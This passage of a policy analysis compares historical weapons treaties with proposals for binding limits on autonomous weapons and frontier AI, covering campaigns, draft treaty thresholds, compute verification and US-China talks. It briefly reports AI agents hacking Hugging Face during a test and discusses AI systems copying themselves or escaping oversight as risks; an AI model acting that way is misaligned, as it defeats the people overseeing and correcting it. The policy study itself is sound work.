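A government can count its anti-personnel mines and destroy them, but autonomy is harder to isolate because many weapons can operate autonomously in one mode and not in another. Ships have carried guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically since the 1980s, and Israel's Harpy drone has hunted radars without an operator since the 1990s. A broad ban would cover defences that navies consider essential. China's 2018 proposal had the opposite problem of being too narrow. It described unacceptable weapons as ones that nobody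 could switch off and that learned to exceed their instructions. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so states would give up almost nothing by banning it.

Campaigners can fairly answer that negotiators usually settle definitions during a negotiation, as they did for cluster munitions. The September report also provides a definition to start from, but it leaves open which weapons within that definition armies should give up.

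The lack of identifiable victims is more damaging. A surgeon in Cambodia could recognise a mine injury, and a survivor could describe it to the Senate. After a drone strike, the wounds and wreckage may look the same whether a person or a program chose the target. The proof is usually in software and mission records that the attacker keeps. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that the drones used against retreating fighters in Libya the year before had probably included a Turkish-made model able to attack without an operator. The panel did not establish that this drone had chosen its own targets or killed anyone.

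Campaigners now say that autonomous weapons already have victims. "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians," Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). NPR's more cautious report of the same day describes the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous and says that humans remain in control for now. It also cites a United Nations finding that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, but the finding does not show whether those drones were autonomous. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, made the more defensible claim that armies are already using AI "in the targeting cycle". This could include software that suggests targets for an officer to approve, which many proposed bans would not cover.

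Campaigners can win a ban before a weapon has any victims. In 1995 the CCW's parties agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet used in war. But armies had little use for blinding lasers, while many of them very much want autonomous weapons. Supporters expect such weapons to react faster than people and to keep soldiers out of danger. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, so a drone that can finish an attack alone has an advantage. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. The landmine campaign could recruit retired generals such as Schwarzkopf, but a campaign against autonomous weapons would find that much harder now.

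Campaigners also point to public opinion. In an October 2026 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 94 per cent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. The institute has an interest in the result, and a question about "control" also wins support from people who would oppose a ban. A month later, the British government still resisted binding rules.

### Rosert and Sauer's criticism

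Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists who want regulation, argued in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) that campaigners against autonomous weapons made a strategic mistake by copying the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. Those earlier campaigners could point to a particular kind of weapon, describe what it did to people, and ask for a ban on the whole category. Rosert and Sauer think this model fits autonomous weapons badly because autonomy is a complicated function spread across many systems, and its harm is hard to see.

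Rosert and Sauer recommend two changes. The first is to stop relying on the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, which was Sharkey's original point and came directly from the landmine campaign. Engineers may solve that problem. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than frightened or vengeful soldiers do, and if he is right, the objection becomes a reason to use autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first and argue that it is wrong to let an algorithm decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, made the same argument to NPR, calling this a moral line and "not something that you can fix with better technology".

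The dignity argument still applies as the technology improves, but it has other weaknesses. A person killed by an artillery shell fired from 30 kilometres away has not obviously died with more dignity than one killed by an autonomous drone. Governments have also agreed to clear rules about protecting civilians but disagree about what dignity requires in war.

They also recommend asking for a general duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a type of weapon. This avoids much of the trouble over definitions and allows different degrees of control for a missile defence system and a drone that hunts people. The campaign had already begun to move in this direction. In November 2019 it proposed a treaty that would require meaningful human control and prohibit certain systems, and the ICRC has asked for a similar combination since 2021.

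The talks remained blocked after these changes, so framing was probably not the main obstacle. In November 2026, Russia objected to negotiating at all, and no wording about dignity or control would have overcome that objection. Rosert and Sauer explain more convincingly why the campaign has not won over governments in the middle, such as Germany and France, which might accept a duty to maintain human control more readily than a ban.

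### Whether to leave the CCW

Tegmark has urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere". They could open negotiations in the General Assembly, as governments did for the nuclear ban. The United States and Russia could attend and argue there, but could not block a text. Or a sponsor state could call a separate conference, as Canada and Norway did, and set conditions for taking part. Possible sponsors include the group of seven and the six other governments that joined the ICRC and others in September 2026 to hold a New York forum that called for negotiations (Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026)).

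The CCW's record is a good reason to move negotiations elsewhere. Its parties last adopted a protocol in 2003, and the same few governments will still be able to veto a new one in 2028. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026, and that deadline is about to pass. Delay also gives armies time to buy autonomous weapons and plan around them, which makes the weapons harder to give up. Enough states are also willing to proceed. About 50 governments supported a worldwide mine ban when Axworthy issued his invitation, and roughly twice as many now favour or would consider binding rules on autonomous weapons.

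The case against leaving depends on which states would join. Britain and France both signed the mine treaty, but Britain is now resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons and France wants only some of them. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay away. A treaty without these countries would bind mostly governments that have few such weapons. It might still stigmatise the weapons, as the mine ban did, but stigma works poorly when outsiders cannot tell that a government has used them. A government facing an armed rival outside the treaty would also have a reason to stay out, the same one that led Russia's neighbours to abandon the mine ban.

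The November decision also makes this a difficult time to start a separate process. The Ottawa Process had no competing talks in Geneva in 1997. Now official talks will run there for two years, and a hesitant government can cite them as a reason not to join talks elsewhere. The states that want a treaty also agreed to the Geneva talks. They could still draft a text in parallel, which would let them move quickly if the experts fail in 2028.

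Such a text would have the best chance if it were narrow. The Mine Ban Treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, and states could similarly prohibit autonomous weapons that target people while only regulating those that attack missiles, radars or vehicles. The ICRC has proposed roughly this since 2021. This approach would let navies and air forces keep the systems they already depend on and prohibit the weapons that most alarm the public. But infantry are a major target of drones in Ukraine, so armies would still have to give up something they increasingly want.

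## Who is pressing for binding limits on frontier AI

Diplomats working on autonomous weapons at least have a forum, a definition and a majority that favours rules. But governments have not begun to negotiate binding limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Those who want such limits include scientists, campaigners, a few heads of government and, with reservations, the heads of some companies that build the models, but they ask for quite different things.

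*International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) describes three kinds of binding rule that states could adopt. They could prohibit certain uses, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons. They could regulate development, for example by requiring tests before release. Or they could control the chips developers need, which governments can count and track. Baker points out that a rule about uses does little if developers lose control of a system they are using for a permitted purpose.

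### The law that already exists

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, concluded the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed it. China took no part. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. At the end of 2025 it still lacked the ratifications it needed.

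The treaty would have the same gaps even if more states ratified it. It requires parties to ensure that public authorities' AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to assess risks, and to give people a way to complain. For private companies, each state may apply these rules or take other measures. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to national security. It also leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights. Developers train frontier models and first look for dangerous abilities at this stage, before release. The treaty sets no limit on a model's abilities and does not provide for inspectors.

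Domestic and regional laws go further. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). These laws bind companies, but they create no obligations between the American and Chinese governments.

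Everything else is a declaration or a pledge, and a company that breaks a pledge may damage its reputation but does not break the law. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged at a summit at Bletchley Park in England that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. At a summit in Seoul the next year, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* (2025) reports that research has found companies honour such commitments only about 52 per cent of the time. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November 2026 to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

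### Bengio, Hinton and Russell

Three computer scientists have done the most to make the case for binding limits respectable. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind current AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely and won a Nobel Prize the following year. Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Hinton. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and had already signed the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons.

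Scientists who want binding limits reach the press most easily, but they also reach legislators. In July 2023 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to a U.S. Senate subcommittee alongside Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Russell asked for a licensing system and for the power to remove rule-breaking systems from the market. Congress has not passed such a law.

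Bengio has the most direct route to governments. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit and about a hundred experts help write. The report reviews the evidence and makes no policy recommendations, which is largely why governments with opposing policies can support it. The United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel. In September 2026 the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the warning and the speeches that followed.

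Bengio also campaigns in his own name. In October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to the companies' staff. Meselson and Perry Robinson combined expert advice with advocacy for decades, so the two roles can go together. But a government that dislikes the next assessment can now easily dismiss its chairman as an advocate.

The scientists have gained a shared body of evidence and a great deal of attention, but no binding limit. None of the three is known to have a friend in the White House who controls what the president reads, as Meselson did in 1969.

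### From red lines to a draft treaty

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures and over 70 organisations called on governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Hinton and Bengio signed. The proposed lines cover both human uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, and actions by AI systems themselves, such as copying themselves without human oversight. The organisers expected governments to choose the lines, scientists to work out how to verify them, and treaty negotiations to follow. With less than a month until the deadline, governments have not agreed on a list.

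The signatories of the 2025 call for binding rules included a co-founder of OpenAI and employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Datamation noted that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Amodei had not signed. Both had signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but did not commit them to any specific action.

A month later the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on autonomous weapons, called for a more drastic measure, a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks). The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for building it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did people who agree on little else, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, President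 Barack Obama's national security adviser. The statement could attract such a range of people because it was only one sentence long and didn't say how anyone would enforce the ban.

By September 2026 the institute was asking for something more detailed. Anthony Aguirre, its president, listed four measures that every country should adopt immediately:

- **Licences.** Companies would have to guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before developing it and again before releasing it.
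- **Liability.** Companies would pay for serious harm, and their executives could face criminal charges.
- **A halt.** Development of the most dangerous capabilities would stop, above all AI that improves itself.
- **Exclusion.** Countries would shut companies that did not comply out of their markets.

A country can pass any of these measures without a treaty, and one with a large enough market could influence companies abroad. But a government without frontier AI companies of its own cannot directly halt frontier development, so the third measure depends on the United States and China.

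The most complete draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and the book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Baker had complained in 2024 that calls for binding rules contained no detailed proposals. The draft provides one and includes numbers.

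The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which could refuse or pause them. Smaller runs would need no approval. The proposed ceiling is a tenth of the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and applies its strictest rules.

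The agency would also monitor chips. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a cluster at the limit, running at its full theoretical speed, would need two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. It would need only 73 days to reach the ceiling for further training, and about a week to reach the level at which a developer has to report. Real training runs more slowly, but the limit on chips protects the main prohibition much better than it protects the ceiling for further training or the reporting rule.

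The drafters borrowed heavily from the CWC, including a conference of parties, an executive council and challenge inspections. Under the CWC, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. The draft would instead require a majority of a 15-member council to approve one, so a suspected state would need far fewer allies on the council to block it. However, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat but no veto. States outside the treaty would lose access to the relevant chips, whereas the Mine Ban Treaty imposes no penalty for staying out.

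The drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law" and call their numbers guesses. They expect that governments would divide the contents among several treaties. No government has adopted the text, but lawyers who know how to write treaties have begun to take an interest. In September 2026, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) urged the profession to work on regulating AI internationally. Harold Koh was the U.S. State Department's chief lawyer under Obama.

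### Company insiders

Some of the best-informed critics worked for the companies until recently. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

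Like Pasechnik's and Alibek's, their testimony matters because outsiders have few other ways to learn what happens inside. Coxon's resignation helped bring a surge of public attention to the risks of AI. But people who resign give up their influence over later decisions, and a company can replace them.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise the limits over time. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) also describes their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

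The limit would be set in terms of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, that actually comes next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model assigns the right word a probability of one half the first time and one eighth the second, the geometric mean is one quarter and the perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so companies would agree not to go below a set value.

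Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developers reward success. This training can make a model much better at, say, breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. If Kaplan is right, companies could stay within the agreed limit while their models became more dangerous.

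The exchange resembles the arguments in Geneva over what inspectors should count, but no government took part in it. Altman and Brockman proposed an agreement between companies, which could work faster than a treaty but would not bind any state, and a company could leave it.

Critics charge that AI companies ask for rules that suit them. Datamation reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google had consistently resisted third-party oversight and preferred non-binding promises that look responsible. Critics also suspect that expensive licences would keep out smaller competitors, and that companies propose measures on which they expect to do well.

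The companies answer that common rules would restrain them first, and that stopping alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

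Those three requests would require little of the companies, and the first is too vague to require anything. But under the November proposal, a company that reached a limit without adequate safeguards would have to stop. This makes the charge less convincing than it was in 2025, but it will be hard to dismiss until the companies accept a limit that outsiders can check and enforce.

### Leaders at the United Nations

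The most active sponsors so far are Finland and Norway. On 21 September 2026, in New York, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal. Støre had started the talks that led to the ban on cluster munitions.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the text and the first 22 signatories. They represent 20 countries, because two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, though Aguirre counts 22 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number at 21 countries and the Commission. The first signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Nobody signed for the United States, China, Britain or France.

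The leaders asked companies to develop safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain thresholds. This last request points towards a treaty, but it asks members only to explore the idea and sets no date. It is odd to ask companies for mandatory testing, since only a government can make testing mandatory, and the signatories could do so in their own countries without waiting for anyone else.

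The next day António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his last address to the assembled leaders. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, also pressed for stronger controls, although France had not been among the first to sign. President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern the technology.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced a separate plan on 30 November. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree on a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the prime minister's office, says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

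The G20 is attractive because the United States and China both belong to it. But it works by consensus and issues declarations, so either country could weaken or block the compact. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Belgium, by contrast, banned landmines at home before there was an international treaty against them.

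### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump met Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, in May, September and November 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that their governments planned to hold talks on AI in September, the first under Trump's administration.

During Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new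 working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November meeting that the United States and China would share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

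Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him first on "any military decisions" and then, in the same interview, on "no major military operation". The second version would allow a drone to choose its own target in a small attack. China's account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The promise Bessent described seems to extend Xi's 2024 promise with President Joe Biden that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise concerns how armies use AI and places no limit on building more capable models.

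On the same trip, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to keep their lead. Three days before the meeting, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

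China's stated position is much friendlier to international rules than that of the United States. In July Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and in Shenzhen he asked the United States to help prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai that month (Asia Times, 2026). China gives up little by calling for rules while the United States refuses them, and common standards could help Chinese companies that American export controls have held back. Neither motive shows that Xi is insincere, but he has not yet had to say what China would stop doing.

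The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Filled and empty roles

The historical treaties depended on several kinds of people, and only some of them have counterparts in the debate on frontier AI:

| Role | Earlier example | Closest counterpart now | State of the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists who establish the facts | Reiss and the survey of children's teeth | Bengio's assessment and the UN panel | Filled |
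| Adviser trusted by a leader's inner circle | Meselson, through Kissinger | No known advocate of binding limits | Empty |
| Coalition with a single demand | Williams and the ICBL | The Future of Life Institute and the red lines group | Partly filled |
| Sponsor state | Canada under Axworthy | Norway and Finland, and perhaps Britain | Partly filled |
| Author of a complete text | Austria for mines, Evans for chemicals | The draft by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute | Filled only outside government |
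| Supportive industry | Chemical manufacturers | OpenAI and Anthropic | Disputed |
| Officials who test inspections | The British officials behind managed access | None known | Empty |
| Chair of the negotiations | Von Wagner | None, as there are no negotiations | Empty |
| Great-power leader who wants a treaty | George H. W. Bush | Neither Trump nor, on present evidence, Xi | Empty |

The campaign has many members but, unlike the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), has not agreed on what to ask for. A government that wanted to satisfy the campaigners would have to choose among red lines, a ban on superintelligence, national licences and a cap on training, and supporters of one proposal may regard another as useless or extreme.

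Støre and Stubb have gathered governments but have not offered a draft treaty, a deadline or a conference. Burnham has a forum and a year but has not promised a binding agreement. Nobody has yet brought together governments, a draft treaty, a deadline and a conference to agree binding limits on AI, as Canada and Austria did for land mines, though no rule prevents Norway or another state from doing so.

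AI companies are the least reliable counterpart to the groups that supported earlier treaties. They earn their money from the models that a treaty would limit, whereas the chemical manufacturers earned almost nothing from weapons. AI companies also have trade secrets, but protecting those would settle only part of their objection.

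## What the precedents imply about an AI treaty and its timing

Advocates of binding limits on frontier AI often cite the treaties on germ weapons, gas and landmines as evidence that such limits are achievable. The argument has three premises:

1. Frontier AI resembles the earlier cases in the features that made those treaties possible.
2. People can fill the same roles again.
3. They have enough time.

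If one of these is false, a treaty might still be possible, but the earlier treaties would be weak evidence for it.

### Five features compared

| Feature | Germ weapons | Chemical weapons | Landmines | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to owners | Low for states with nuclear weapons | Moderate, mainly for retaliation | Low for most states, higher for Russia's neighbours | Very high | Very high, for armies and economies |
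| Capable actors | Few large programmes, but many countries with the skills | Dozens of countries with a chemical industry | 54 producing countries at the peak | Nine states | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Ease of checking | Very hard | Feasible with inspectors on site | Easy for declared stocks | Feasible for missiles and large tests | Feasible for large data centres, very hard for research |
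| Visible victims | Almost none | Many, as at Halabja | Many, including survivors who could testify | Many, from the bombings of 1945 and later from fallout | Few so far |
| Private commercial interest | None in the weapons, though drug companies feared inspectors | Almost none in the weapons, but large in related chemicals | A few arms makers | Government contractors | Enormous, in the models a treaty would limit |

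Advocates of an AI treaty benefit most from the small number of actors able to develop frontier AI. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, reports that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities remain primarily in the United States and China. An agreement between two governments could therefore cover most frontier development, whereas the landmine campaign had to win over scores of countries. Large data centres also help because inspectors can count them, much as governments counted warships between the world wars.

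The biggest obstacle for advocates of an AI treaty is the technology's economic value. The American germ weapons programme cost about $7 million a year in 1969. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies will make $527 billion of capital investments in 2026, while the European Union set aside €1 billion to enforce its AI Act. Not all of the $527 billion is for AI, but the companies can still spend far more than the officials who would supervise them.

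The lack of visible victims is a smaller handicap, as the early ban on blinding lasers suggests.

On these five features, frontier AI is closest to nuclear weapons, whose owners accepted only limits that left their arsenals intact. A similar AI agreement would keep dangerous capabilities from other countries and terrorists while American and Chinese companies continued their work. But a government that guards its warheads well has little to fear from them, whereas an AI developer could lose control of its own model. This difference helps advocates of a stronger agreement because it gives the owners a selfish reason to limit themselves, if their leaders believe the danger is real.

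### What inspectors could check

New chips are the easiest thing to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain that depends on very few companies. ASML alone makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, TSMC makes almost all of those chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply their high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at a few factories could register every new AI chip and follow it to a declared data centre.

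Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder but might miss about a million chips.

Satellites can spot a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a government trying to hide a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

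A hidden site of 10,000 chips running at full theoretical speed would perform about 10¹⁹ operations a second, enough to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty in 28 hours. Other proposals set the ceiling at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷, which the same site would reach in 12 days and in just over three years. A higher ceiling is easier to enforce because a cheat would need longer to exceed it, but it might permit models that are already dangerous. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so any fixed ceiling becomes weaker over time.

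At a declared data centre, inspectors would need to know whether the chips were serving customers or training a new model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that the operator keep a register of everything the chips do. Inspectors would rerun a sample of that work on computers both sides trust, then add up the hours to confirm that too few were left for a prohibited training run. They also suggest restricting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still answer customers' questions, which takes little data in or out, but the groups could not exchange the much larger volumes needed to train a model together.

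Later work is more encouraging about using power readings to catch a determined state, which Scher and Thiergart thought would probably be difficult. Chips that train a model together usually repeat the same cycle of calculations in step, which leaves a regular pattern in their electricity use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) showed that a meter outside the chips could detect such training inside a workload declared as serving customers, in most cases within a day. The result applies to training in which the chips work in step, and a government must first let inspectors install the meter.

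Much of the other equipment does not exist yet. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI work:

- **Technical methods.** Security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use.
- **Human methods.** Whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

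The human methods need little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress, and they recommend running pilot programmes and trying to defeat the equipment. The practice inspections that Britain and Australia held in the 1980s served the same purpose for the CWC.

Voluntary audits of AI developers have begun. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A rival government would therefore have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence. An AI inspectorate could protect secrets as the OPCW does,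 but only if both governments trusted its staff.

Inspectors are least likely to be able to check research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the algorithmic improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A secret project would still need more chips eventually, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which is also few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and for a reward to reach a potential whistleblower. But AI systems are taking over more of this research, and copies of a model are much harder to find than people.

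The first premise is therefore only partly true. Inspectors could check large, declared facilities about as well as they check chemical plants, but small-scale research looks more like the biological laboratories that negotiators of the BWC protocol failed to bring under inspection.

### Willing states first

Norway, Finland or another government could invite willing states to write a treaty, as Canada did for landmines. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that the New Delhi summit in February would be too crowded to produce a meaningful agreement, and advised people who want better rules to work out solutions in smaller settings and expand them later. This approach has also produced the quickest treaties.

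A group of willing states might have some power over those that stayed out. ASML is Dutch, two of the three memory makers are South Korean, and TSMC is Taiwanese. If their governments took part, they could block exports of machines and chips to countries that did not accept inspection. The landmine campaigners had no comparable leverage over Russia or China.

It would be very hard to use, though. The three governments would have to restrict some of their most valuable companies and probably defy the United States, which South Korea and Taiwan depend on for protection. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations and could not easily join a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues also find that middle powers have become less keen on strict rules because they fear losing access to frontier AI. Without control over supplies, the treaty would mostly bind countries that do not build frontier models.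 It could set a standard for others to adopt later, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban in nine years.

This route needs a minister like Axworthy, who will name a date before other governments have agreed to one, and a government like Austria's to write the text. These are the easiest roles to fill, because each requires only one government to act.

### A bargain between Washington and Beijing

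Nixon's unilateral renunciation of biological weapons helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention. An American president would lose more by giving up frontier AI, since Nixon still had nuclear weapons to rely on.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models what would happen if the leading country stopped advancing and a rival six months behind did not. In this example, the rival initially gets 81 per cent of its progress by absorbing the leader's advances. That help fades as the gap closes, so the rival needs 12 months to catch up. This partly supports Meselson's argument that weaker countries learn from American research, but stopping alone would keep the leader ahead for only a year.

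The two countries would therefore have to stop together. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow who used to work against money laundering, makes a good case that they could. Wagman argues that the two governments need only agree on avoiding catastrophe, since neither gains if AI systems copy themselves, build their own successors or escape oversight. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI, and both would pause specified kinds of development when those signs appeared. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that it stops being worthwhile.

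This has some support in industry. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", with steps inside companies, between companies and governments, and eventually with China. Presidents Trump and Xi have also moved slightly in this direction. At Shenzhen in November they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without defining it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how their promise about human control of military decisions would work.

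Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that either government would accept enforceable limits now. The United States sees no reason to restrict its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept outsiders examining its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its training methods. This is the dilemma Coe and Vaynman described.

A bargain could also break down over time. In Gan's model, both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. The time the other has to respond falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years. As it falls, both must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating, until one of them spends more than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, that happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts 31.8 months, and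 if it costs twice as much, the two countries never have reason to agree.

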